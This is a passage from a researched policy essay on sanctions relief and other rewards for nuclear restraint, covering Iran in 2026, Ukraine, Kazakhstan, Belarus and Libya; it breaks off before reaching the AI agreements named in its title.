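# Sanctions relief and other rewards for compliance in nuclear nonproliferation, and what they suggest for agreements on AI

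## What counts as a reward for nuclear restraint?

On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which the United States would let Iran sell its oil immediately and would end all US sanctions on Iran as part of a final deal. Iran reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons, agreed to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks, and accepted that its stock of enriched uranium would at least be diluted under international supervision.

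The text is public only in Axios' *READ* (2026), as an American official read it to reporters, so individual words may be inexact, but the structure is clear enough. One government offers another something it wants in return for giving up or limiting work that could lead to a nuclear weapon. The United States and its partners have made such offers to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus after the Soviet collapse, to Libya, to North Korea and, more than once, to Iran. Some of the promised benefits arrived, some came late and some never came.

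### The treaty and the material

Most of these bargains start from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union, since succeeded by Russia) to keep their weapons, but they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it diverts no nuclear material to weapons. In return, these members keep the right to civil nuclear energy, and members that are able to share equipment, materials and knowledge agree to do so. The offers to Libya, Iran and North Korea were additional to these rewards, and came after other governments had concluded that the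 treaty's own terms were not restraining those states.

Much of the bargaining concerns uranium enrichment, because the same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Uranium with less than 20 per cent U-235 is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors use fuel at 3 to 5 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent or above is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon designers generally want about 90 per cent.

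Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the low percentages. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them U-235, and suppose the centrifuges lose none of the seven. Reaching 5 per cent means removing 860 of the other atoms. Going on to 20 per cent means removing another 105, and reaching 90 per cent only about 27 more. A state with a large stock of LEU has therefore already done most of the enrichment a bomb requires, which is why negotiators bargain over stockpiles as well as centrifuges. Down-blending, the dilution in the June memorandum, reverses enrichment by mixing in uranium with a lower share of U-235.

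### Rewards, threats and the baseline

Here the sender is the state or group that offers a reward or imposes a sanction, and the target is the state whose conduct the sender wants to change. A positive inducement, or reward, is a benefit that the sender promises or gives in return for such a change. The word "positive" is needed because scholars sometimes use "inducement" more broadly. The volume edited by Solingen (2012), for example, treats trade, aid and diplomacy together with financial pressure and military threats. Sanctions relief is the easing of sanctions already in force.

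*Getting What You Want* (Nincic 2010) distinguishes two purposes a reward can serve. A state can offer a benefit in exchange for a concession, or it can try to gradually change what people inside the target country want, so that such exchanges become less necessary. Years of trade might serve both purposes, but a sixty-day permit to sell oil can only serve the first.

Threats, security assurances and unconditional aid are easy to confuse with rewards. A threat is a conditional commitment to punish. A security assurance is a promise not to attack the target, or to help it if somebody else does. The June memorandum contained one, a mutual undertaking not to start a war. A target may value such an assurance more than any sum of money, but there is no shipment or bank transfer to show whether it has been delivered. Unconditional aid comes whatever the target does, so it may create goodwill but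 sets no terms for the target to comply with.

In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that whether an act is a reward or a punishment depends on the target's baseline, meaning the future it expected when the sender began trying to influence it. A reward improves on that expectation and a punishment falls short of it. By this definition, a man who expected a $200 bonus and received $100 has not been rewarded.

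Baldwin used the point against the bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling, who had classed inflicting pain until the other side gives way as a threat. Suppose one man rocks a boat and offers to stop if his companion rows. Baldwin would call the rocking a punishment that lowers the companion's expectations, and the offer to stop a promise, because it improves on that lower baseline.

Sanctions relief has the same two stages. The sender first imposes sanctions, and once the target has come to expect them, an offer to lift them is an improvement. *Rewarding in International Law* (van Aaken and Simsek 2021) adopts Baldwin's definition. Removing a penalty the target has come to expect works as a reward, and removing a reward it expects works as a penalty. A state that has sold oil freely for two years will feel threatened by a warning that the sales may stop, even if the sender describes it as withholding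 a favour.

So sanctions relief counts as a reward, but only from some baselines. A government that expects the sanctions to collapse anyway gains little from an offer to lift them. A government that thinks they are unlawful may see relief as the return of something it was owed. Iran's oil earnings held in foreign banks, which the United States undertook in June to make available, are harder to classify. An American negotiator can count their release as a concession, and an Iranian negotiator can count it as the recovery of Iran's own money, without either getting the facts wrong. Baldwin thought the baseline was easy to define but hard to establish in practice, and it must be even harder to establish for closed governments.

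He also noticed that a promise costs the sender money when it succeeds, while a threat does so only when it fails and has to be carried out. A government relying on threats will therefore spend its planning effort on what to do if the target refuses, and has little reason to work out what it owes if the target agrees. Sanctions officials face both problems at once, since they design the measures as a punishment and may later have to dismantle them as a reward.

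### Who delivers, and how fast

Four kinds of reward, provided by different actors, recur in the nuclear cases: sanctions relief, restored trade and finance, technical assistance and diplomatic normalization.

Sanctions relief is quickest where a president controls it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, dated its licence for Iranian oil sales 21 June, four days after the signing. Relief that needs a legislature is slower and more open to dispute. A 2015 US law requires the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress and bars him from easing statutory sanctions during a 30-day review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026), Vice President JD Vance said in June 2026 that the government had a legal opinion that the memorandum did not need congressional approval, and some members of Congress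 criticised the failure to submit it. Ending United Nations sanctions normally requires a new Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. In the European Union, the member states' foreign ministers decide whether to lift sanctions.

A state that lifts sanctions cannot make companies resume trade and finance. Lifting a ban makes a sale legal, but a bank must still agree to handle the payment and an insurer to cover the tanker. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the June licence notes that companies respond to broad, long-lasting permissions and tend to ignore short, conditional ones, especially when the state issuing them has a record of reversing itself. Refusing legal business for fear of penalties or renewed sanctions is called overcompliance. Richard Nephew, who led the American sanctions negotiators in 2013 and 2014, reviewed the first six months of relief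 under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and concluded that the relief had stalled partly because of concern over the sanctions still in place. Trade can take months or years to return after the legal change.

Technical assistance covers reactors and fuel, medical isotopes, and help with dismantling weapons or guarding nuclear material. Governments and the IAEA provide it, but legislatures approve the funding, exporters need licences and contractors do the work. A training course can begin within months, while a power reactor takes years to build. Some of this help also teaches skills that a weapons programme could use.

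Diplomatic normalization means recognition, embassies, official visits and an end to formal isolation. A head of government can grant much of it within days. For the United States, the slow part is removing a country from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can either find that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed and that it is not supporting terrorism, or give Congress 45 days' notice that its government has not supported terrorism for six months. Either way, the government must also give assurances that it will not support terrorism in the future. Because being on the list restricts aid, finance and trade, a country may need this diplomatic reward before economic rewards are worth much.

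Timing also matters within a single deal. Van Aaken and Simsek distinguish rewards for entering a commitment from rewards for keeping it. The oil licence was an entry reward, and the end of sanctions would have been a reward for concluding and carrying out the final deal. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, pointed out that this was unbalanced because Iran could sell oil immediately, while the curbs on enriching and stockpiling uranium remained to be negotiated.

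### The legal forms of relief

"Lifting sanctions" can mean anything from sending one company a letter to repealing a law. The American forms are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What it does | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific licence | Permits one applicant to carry out a particular transaction | Expiry or revocation by the Treasury |
| General licence | Permits anyone who meets its published terms to carry out a class of transactions, without applying | Revocation by the Treasury, at any time and without notice |
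| Waiver | Stops a sanction required by law from applying, usually after a finding that this serves the national interest | Expiry, often after six months, or revocation |
| Suspension | Switches off a measure that stays on the books | The end of a fixed term, or a decision to resume |
| Delisting | Takes a named person, firm or ship off the sanctions list | A new designation |
| Repeal | Removes the underlying law or order | A new law or order |

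The ranking is mainly a guide to durability. Hudáková, Biersteker and Moret (2021), in *Sanctions Relaxation and Conflict Resolution*, studied eleven past cases and found no strict sequence or hierarchy in how senders apply such measures. Delisting a national oil company can be worth more than suspending a minor trade ban. A president can revoke an executive order, which has the force of law, with one signature and restore it with another. A fixed-term suspension ends automatically unless the sender renews it, so it works much like snapback, the restoration of lifted sanctions without a new vote that a single power could block.

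Hudáková and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a sender can reverse any form of relief and so need not lose leverage by easing sanctions. The target has reason to see that reversibility as a defect, since it may give up something it cannot quickly rebuild in exchange for something the sender can cancel. This is one version of the commitment problem, in which a bargain that suits both sides fails because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break it.

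The JCPOA combined several forms of reward. In January 2016 the United States revoked executive orders, delisted people and companies, issued general licences and waived statutory sanctions on foreigners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2018). It promised only to seek legislation ending the statutory sanctions, eight years after the agreement's adoption or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, more than five years before the eight-year mark.

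Nuclear restraint alone may not be enough for a president to end the statutory sanctions on Iran permanently. To terminate most of the main 2010 sanctions law, the president must certify that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has dismantled any nuclear weapons, its chemical and biological weapons, and its ballistic missiles. Waiting for the laws to expire may not help either. Congress has extended the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 from the end of 2026 to 2031, according to Libnanews.

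### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions apply to the citizens, companies and banks of the country that imposes them, and to dealings that pass through its territory or financial system. Secondary sanctions penalize third-country firms and banks that deal with the sanctioned state. For example, a German bank can lose its access to American banks for handling an Iranian payment, even if the payment is legal under German law. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* describes the American measures against Iran as mainly secondary sanctions.

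The build-up of Iran's money abroad is an example of this mechanism. In 2011 Congress threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, but made an exception for countries that were significantly reducing their purchases of Iranian oil. In 2012 it required buyers using that exception to pay into accounts in their own country. Banks elsewhere were unwilling to deal with Iranian banks, and the oil money piled up. Foreign banks themselves restricted the money, to avoid American penalties.

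Relief has to deal with both kinds of sanction, and the June 2026 licence, General License X, dealt fully with neither. It was broad, covering production, sale, shipping and insurance, and even allowed Iranian oil into the United States for payment in dollars. But a foreign refiner that complied with it could still risk a penalty. The licence rested on the president's emergency powers, whereas several of the secondary sanctions come from acts of Congress that only a separate waiver could suspend. Just Security found no indication that the State Department had issued one. The licence also did not permit dealings with the Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian military force that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation and that has a significant role in the country's oil trade.

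Iran struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States answered with air strikes, and OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) revoked the permission with effect from 7 July, sixteen days after the date on the original licence and about six weeks before that licence was due to expire. Firms had ten days to wind up their deals, and any payment they owed to a sanctioned party had to go into a blocked account in the United States. In August and September OFAC also suspended older permissions, including ones for academic exchanges, amateur sport and aircraft safety. Libnanews reports that from 10 September OFAC also applied a presumption that it would refuse applications for specific licences, except where the law requires otherwise or in urgent cases such as a danger to life.

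## What did the former Soviet states receive?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four new countries. Russia kept those on its own soil, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sent theirs to Russia by the end of 1996. In return, these three received reactor fuel, money for dismantling, debt relief, diplomatic recognition and written security assurances. Most of the material rewards arrived, close to schedule, and the security assurances lasted until 2014.

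### What they had to trade

Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. The fullest account of the bargaining over it is *The Trilateral Process* (2011), by the retired American diplomat Steven Pifer. American, Russian and Ukrainian officials read it in draft. Pifer counts about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads, more than Britain, France and China had together, along with 44 heavy bombers and 176 intercontinental missiles able to carry 1,240 warheads. He estimates that Ukraine also had some 2,500 tactical (short-range) warheads, while the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* lists 2,275. The Arms Control Association also lists 1,410 strategic warheads in Kazakhstan, most of them for 104 SS-18 missiles, and about 100 strategic and 725 tactical warheads in Belarus.

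The tactical warheads all went to Russia in the first half of 1992, before anyone had agreed on a price for them. Belarus and Kazakhstan then settled with Moscow fairly quickly over the strategic weapons. Ukraine held out for security guarantees, payment for the uranium in the warheads, outside funding to destroy the missiles and silos, and a say in how the destruction was done.

Ukrainian soldiers guarded the warheads, but Ukraine probably could not have used them without a lot of work. Both governments said that a missile launch needed orders from both presidents, and the Russians had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. Soon after independence, missile force officers told Ukrainian ministries that the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, and that replacing and maintaining them would cost at least billions of dollars. Ukraine was bargaining with an asset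 that was losing value, which may partly explain why fairly modest sums were enough for a deal.

### Lisbon, 1992: recognition before money

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty in July 1991 to cut their strategic forces, but the Soviet Union dissolved before the US Senate could consider it. On 23 May 1992, in Lisbon, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed a protocol that made the four successor states parties to the treaty. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, their leaders committed to eliminating all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years.

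The protocol offered status rather than money. This mattered most to Ukraine, whose claim to be a successor to the Soviet Union Moscow generally resisted. Pifer calls the protocol the only legal document in which Russia accepted that claim. The United States and Russia gave up very little by granting this status, but Ukrainian politicians used it for the next two years to argue that a successor state owned the weapons it had inherited and should be paid for them.

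Belarus joined the NPT on 22 July 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1995), and Kazakhstan joined in February 1994. Ukraine took until December 1994, mainly because its parliament, the Rada, resisted. In November 1993 the Rada ratified START I with conditions. It claimed that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads, and it demanded guarantees and compensation, including for the tactical warheads that had already left the country.

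### The Trilateral Statement

At a summit in Massandra, Crimea, in September 1993, the presidents of Russia and Ukraine agreed that Russia would take the warheads and return their uranium as reactor fuel. The deal collapsed almost immediately, amid criticism in Kyiv that Ukraine had given up too much and a quarrel over whether someone had deleted the word "all" from Ukraine's promise to transfer all the weapons. The United States then decided to join the talks, which it had been content to leave to the two governments.

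The former Soviet states received American money. In 1991 Congress authorised a first $400 million to help reduce the Soviet arsenal, through a programme named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and later called Cooperative Threat Reduction. American officials at first refused to give Ukraine any of this until its parliament, the Rada, had ratified START I and approved joining the NPT. In June 1993 they offered instead to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. The Ukrainian government could meet this condition without waiting for the hostile Rada, and it began removing warheads from the older missiles that summer.

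Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to transfer every warhead on its territory to Russia. In return, Russia would supply reactor fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) containing low-enriched uranium worth as much as the highly enriched uranium in the strategic warheads. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn-Lugar money, out of nearly $800 million for the four successor states. The presidents also promised Kazakhstan and Belarus "fair and timely compensation" for the uranium in their warheads.

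Two of the terms were too awkward to publish, so the presidents put them in private letters. Kravchuk promised that the last warhead would leave by 1 June 1996, which he wanted to keep from his domestic critics because it was much earlier than START I's seven-year limit required. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads, which Russia wanted to hide from other former Soviet republics in case they asked for the same. In February 1994 the two governments agreed that Russia would provide this compensation by writing off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's debt. Ukraine owed Russia $1.5 billion to $2 billion for natural gas, and an American negotiator had pointed out that Russia had little prospect of collecting it, so the write-off probably cost Russia much less than its face value.

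### Warheads one way, fuel the other

The annex to the statement set the terms of the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of LEU and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads. In February the two sides agreed on monthly schedules for both the fuel and the warheads.

Splitting up the trade this way limited what either side could lose. If the fuel stopped coming, Ukraine could stop the trains and would have lost at most one month's warheads. Russia had the same protection. Ukrainian monitors could also watch the Russians take the warheads apart, which addressed the fear that Russia would put them back on its own missiles.

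Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to make the first fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million, to be deducted from what American buyers would later owe Russia for diluted weapons uranium. The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March 1994. Ukrainian officials complained that the Russians were slow to send fuel, then reported in April that it had begun to arrive. Shipments of warheads and fuel continued after that, with short delays and some complaints. The last two trains carrying warheads left on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline.

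The most serious late problem arose in May 1996, when only the final warheads were left to move. Russia and Ukraine disagreed over the debt write-off for the tactical weapons, and the dispute threatened to stop the shipments until they resolved it. The write-off was the one large payment they had not matched step by step with deliveries, since the tactical warheads had gone four years earlier. The remaining strategic warheads were the last thing Ukraine could withhold to get the write-off.

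The rewards promised to Ukraine are listed below. The amounts come from the agreements, Pifer, and the American-Ukrainian statement of March 1994 in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994).

| Promise | Value | When it came | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar assistance | $177 million committed by March 1994, with another $175 million intended | From the mid-1990s; the last missile silo came down in October 2001 | Help with destroying missiles, silos and bombers, and converting arms factories |
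| Reactor fuel | Equivalent to the HEU in the strategic warheads, less processing costs; first instalment 100 tonnes of LEU | From April 1994, alongside the warhead shipments | Fuel assemblies for Ukrainian power stations |
| Debt relief | $400–520 million | Amount agreed in February 1994; final dispute settled in May 1996 | Write-off of debt owed to Russia |
| Wider American aid | Part of a $700 million package, which included Nunn-Lugar money; $200 million announced for fiscal year 1995 | Through the second half of the 1990s | Support for economic and political reform |
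| Recognition | No price | 1992 to 1997 | Successor status, presidential visits, a US–Ukraine charter, a NATO partnership |
| Security assurances | No price | 5 December 1994 | Six written commitments |

Some of these sums overlap, so adding up the column would overstate the total. They are also what governments planned to spend, and it could take years for committed Nunn-Lugar money to pay for demolishing a silo, though the silos were eventually demolished. Pifer credits the settlement with opening the way to the wider aid that made Ukraine one of the largest recipients of American assistance by the late 1990s.

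The fuel counts as a reward only if Ukraine was not already entitled to the value of the uranium. The United States accepted that Ukraine had a right to that value but avoided the question of who owned the warheads. Ukrainian deputies saw the fuel as payment for their own property, much as Iran sees its frozen oil earnings as its own money. The dismantling money was more clearly a reward, since Ukraine had no earlier claim to it.

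### Buying the uranium outright

Separately from the missiles, Kazakhstan had about 600 kilograms of HEU, most of it enriched to around 90 per cent, in a poorly protected store at the Ulba metallurgical plant in the east of the country. At 25 kilograms a weapon, a common rule of thumb, it was enough for about two dozen bombs. Kazakhstan told the United States about the material and agreed to sell it. In the autumn of 1994 an American team spent several weeks repacking it in an operation called Project Sapphire. In November US military aircraft flew it to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, and it went on by road to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in money and goods.

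Sapphire was about as simple as such a bargain can be. The whole stock left in one operation, so neither government had to trust the other to keep its word for years afterwards.

In February 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads into low-enriched uranium and sell it to the United States for power-station fuel. By the last shipment in December 2013, the "Megatons to Megawatts" deal had delivered more than 14,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and earned Russia around $17 billion. For much of that time, the fuel supplied close to half of America's nuclear electricity.

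The uranium purchase continued through disputes over price and American-Russian quarrels over Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia, most likely because both sides had a commercial interest in it. American power companies needed the fuel and paid for it, so most of the money did not depend on Congress renewing an aid budget every year. The diluted uranium also could not be used in weapons unless someone enriched it again. Ukraine benefited indirectly. American officials told Russia that the purchase could go ahead only if Ukraine was fairly paid for uranium from warheads on its territory, and the $60 million advance came from the same contract.

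The purchase also gives a rough idea of the rate at which Ukraine exchanged warheads for fuel. At 29 tonnes of fuel per tonne of HEU, Ukraine's first 100 tonnes of fuel would correspond to about 3.4 tonnes of HEU, or 17 kilograms for each of the 200 warheads. That seems plausible after deducting processing costs.

### Paying the scientists

Even with the weapons removed, the former Soviet states still had thousands of people who knew how to make them, many of whom were unpaid. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up an International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine founded a sister centre in Kyiv, which opened in 1995. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, foreign governments chose which to fund, and the centres paid the participants directly and free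 of tax. Paying individuals made it harder for an institute or ministry to divert the money.

Unlike a shipment of fuel, a grant paid for a scientist's time for a few years, after which the funders had to decide whether to renew it. The host country could also end the arrangement. Russia announced its withdrawal from the Moscow centre in 2010 and left in 2015, after which the organisation moved to Kazakhstan. It is hard to know how much proliferation the grants prevented, because many recipients would never have worked for a foreign weapons programme anyway.

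### The Budapest assurances

Ukraine's first demand had been for security, and it got the least solid answer. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine handed over its documents for joining the NPT, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum with it. Belarus and Kazakhstan received parallel memoranda. The Ukrainian text, published in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six clauses. The three powers undertook:

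1. to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. to refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter;
3. to refrain from economic coercion designed to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests;
4. to seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
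5. not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state;
6. to consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arose about these commitments.

Almost none of these commitments were new. In each of the first five clauses, the three powers "reaffirm" a commitment or obligation. The American drafters had taken these from promises the United States had already made to all members of the NPT or in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration of principles for relations between European states. Secretary of State James Baker had agreed to offer assurances only on that condition. The Americans refused Ukraine's request for a treaty because it would have needed the Senate's consent. They also avoided the word "guarantee", which suggested the kind of commitment they gave NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use a single word for "guarantee"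 and "assurance", so American officials stated for the negotiating record of the Trilateral Statement that the word meant "assurance", the weaker of the two, and the other two delegations confirmed this.

The memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine against a conventional invasion. Clause 4 covers only nuclear attack, and refers the matter to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. For a conventional invasion, the only collective step is consultation under clause 6, which the Ukrainians had been keen to add.

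Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, then launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. These acts broke the first two clauses. In January 2016, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, denied any violation, saying the memorandum "contains only one obligation", the one against using nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* calls this "patently and absurdly false", and the text of the six clauses supports that judgment. When Ukraine called for consultations in March 2014, the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Lavrov did not take part.

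Rose Gottemoeller, who had worked on the Trilateral Statement and was later the State Department's senior arms control official, defended the memorandum itself. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *No need to change Budapest Memorandum*, she said the fault lay with a signatory that had broken its word, and that the breach had led to economic sanctions on Russia. Those sanctions, and the weapons the United States and Britain later sent to Ukraine, went beyond what the memorandum required. They helped Ukraine somewhat but did not restore the borders in clause 1.

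By 2014 most of the material rewards could no longer be taken back. Ukraine had burned the fuel in its reactors, contractors had destroyed the silos, and Russia had written off the debt. The security assurances, however, had to be honoured every year, and Ukraine had nothing comparable to withhold in return once its warheads had gone to Russia.

### Did American sanctions on Belarus break the bargain?

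The United States and Belarus argued over Clause 3 long before Russia's invasion. Late in 2007 the United States imposed sanctions on Belarus's state petrochemical group over the treatment of President Alexander Lukashenko's opponents. Belarus's ambassador in Washington replied that the United States had promised in Budapest not to take economic action against his country. The dispute worsened in 2008, when both countries recalled their ambassadors.

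Belarus repeated the charge for years. It registered its memorandum with the United Nations in September 2012, nearly eighteen years after Lukashenko signed it. That December, it cited the registration in a statement to the OSCE, the main European security organisation, accusing the United States of continuing to "grossly violate" the commitment (Delegation of Belarus to the OSCE, *Statement by the Permanent Delegation of the Republic of Belarus*, 2012). Ukraine registered its own memorandum in October 2014, after losing Crimea. Registration may help a government present the text as a treaty, but it does not settle whether it is one. Thomas Grant has used the memorandum in the *Polish Yearbook of International Law* to examine how lawyers tell a legal instrument from a political one.

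David Kramer, a State Department official, gave the first American answer, calling the sanctions "wholly consistent with our political commitments and our obligations", as quoted in Charter 97's *David Kramer* (2007). The US embassy in Minsk gave the reasoning in April 2013, saying that the memorandum was politically rather than legally binding and that the sanctions aimed to protect human rights and stop weapons proliferation, not to gain any advantage for the United States.

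The wording supports the American position. Clause 3 bans only economic coercion that is "designed to subordinate" the exercise of Belarus's sovereign rights to the interest of the state applying it "and thus to secure advantages of any kind", not sanctions in general. On Belarus's reading, it would have become permanently immune to American sanctions by giving up nuclear weapons, whatever its government did afterwards, and it is hard to believe that any of the signatories meant that. Belarus also weakened its own case by contradicting itself. Its diplomats described the pledge as given in exchange for the weapons, but its Foreign Ministry has also said that the renunciation was "never subject to any conditions or reservations". Belarus had in fact joined the NPT more than sixteen months before anyone signed the memorandum.

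But under the American reading, the clause has little practical value. Any government can say that its sanctions serve a principle rather than an interest, and the memorandum provides only for consultation, with no one to judge the claim. Ukraine also seems to have expected little from the clause. In 2013, Russia used trade sanctions to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. This was a much clearer case of economic coercion, yet Brookings' *Getting rid of nukes* notes that Kyiv did not invoke the memorandum.

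The United States eased and restored sanctions on Belarus as the country's domestic politics changed. It eased the petrochemical measures by licence, then announced in March 2021 that it would not renew the licence for nine state companies when it expired on 26 April (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). In December 2025 it lifted sanctions on Belarusian potash, a fertiliser, as Lukashenko freed 123 prisoners, including the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Ales Beliatski (Euronews, 2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Belarus frees a further 250 political prisoners* (2026) describes another exchange in March 2026, in which the United States agreed to drop sanctions on several more companies. These deals fit the American claim that the sanctions were about political prisoners. They also mean that Belarus has been trading prisoners for relief that, by its own reading of the Budapest text, the United States already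 owed it.

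## What did Libya receive for ending its weapons programmes?

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within three years it was free of almost all sanctions, had full diplomatic relations with the United States and was selling oil to American buyers again. But nobody had written a schedule like Ukraine's, which matched each month's warhead transfers with a month's supply of fuel. Libya and the United States later disagreed about what else Libya was owed, and in 2011 American and British forces helped to overthrow the government that had made the bargain.

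### Two sets of sanctions, two demands

Libya was under both UN and American sanctions. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and American and British investigators named two Libyan officials as the main suspects. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo and restrictions on air travel in 1992, then added a limited asset freeze and a ban on selling oil equipment to Libya in 1993. The American sanctions were older and broader. President Reagan had banned most trade and frozen Libyan assets in January 1986, and a 1996 law exposed foreign companies to penalties if they invested more than $40 million a year in Libya's oil industry.

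Until the late 1990s the United States wanted Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, out of power, so he had little to gain from conceding on anything. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), describes how this changed. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to lift the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing for trial in The Hague. The American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Pauly calls this "disentangling" the demands. Libya could now get relief from the UN sanctions by surrendering the suspects, even if it did not yet trust the Americans enough to discuss weapons.

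Flynt Leverett worked on Libya at the State Department in 2001. In *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb* (2004), he recalls that American negotiators consistently told the Libyans that settling Lockerbie would end only the UN sanctions.

The United States did not give up much by separating the two. Russia, China, the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity were already pressing it to compromise over the trial, and American officials wanted to settle the matter before support for the UN sanctions broke down, while the sanctions still gave them some leverage.

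The separation also had a drawback, because partial sanctions relief left Libya freer to shop for weapons, which the Lockerbie bargain did not cover. After the Security Council suspended its sanctions in April 1999, Libya renewed its contacts with foreign suppliers of chemical weapons materials, according to a CIA report cited in the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. In late 2001 or early 2002 it bought a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for between $100 million and $200 million, from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

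### What came when

The table lists Libya's steps beside the rewards that came with them or soon after. Most of the dates are from the Arms Control Association.

| Date | Libya's step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Hands over the two Lockerbie suspects | Security Council suspends its sanctions |
| August–September 2003 | Accepts responsibility for the bombing and agrees to compensate the families | Security Council ends its sanctions on 12 September; the United States abstains and keeps its own |
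| 19 December 2003 | Announces the end of its nuclear and chemical programmes and accepts limits on its missiles | President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair publicly welcome the decision |
| January–February 2004 | Lets the United States fly out about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile documents and components | United States lifts its travel ban on 26 February |
| March–April 2004 | Sends 13 kilograms of HEU to Russia; accepts wider IAEA inspections | United States permits most trade from 23 April and stops applying the 1996 law to Libya |
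| By September 2004 | Has given up everything it bought from Khan | On 20 September Bush ends most remaining sanctions, unfreezes assets and allows direct flights |
| May–June 2006 | Continues to comply | Full diplomatic relations; removal from the US terrorism list; a British pledge not to use force |
| August–October 2008 | Pays $1.5 billion to settle American claims over past attacks | United States restores Libya's immunity from terrorism lawsuits |

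The economic relief came quickly. A month after the announcement, Leverett guessed that the American sanctions might be lifted by the end of 2004, and most were gone by September. Bush could act quickly because the main trade ban rested on his emergency powers. He also wanted to, because he and Blair hoped Libya would serve as a model for other governments, and slow or grudging relief would have spoiled the example. In May 2005 an American official told a conference of NPT members that Libya had been "amply rewarded".

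Libya stayed on the American terrorism list for 21 months after September 2004. The listing ruled out American arms sales, restricted exports of goods with military uses, and required the United States to oppose loans to Libya from international lenders. The United States restored full relations on 31 May 2006, when its liaison office in Tripoli became an embassy (Congressional Research Service, 2010). In October 2007 Libya won a seat on the Security Council, which had been punishing it a few years before.

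The reward Libya needed most was the oil trade. In 2003 it was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, its equipment was rusting for lack of investment, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. American companies were keen to return, and from February 2004 the United States let them negotiate for the holdings they had lost to the sanctions. American imports from Libya, mostly oil, rose from nothing in 2003 to about $4 billion in 2008. Oil was unusually expensive that year, so the figure overstates the growth in volume, but Libya clearly received this reward.

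### What had Washington promised?

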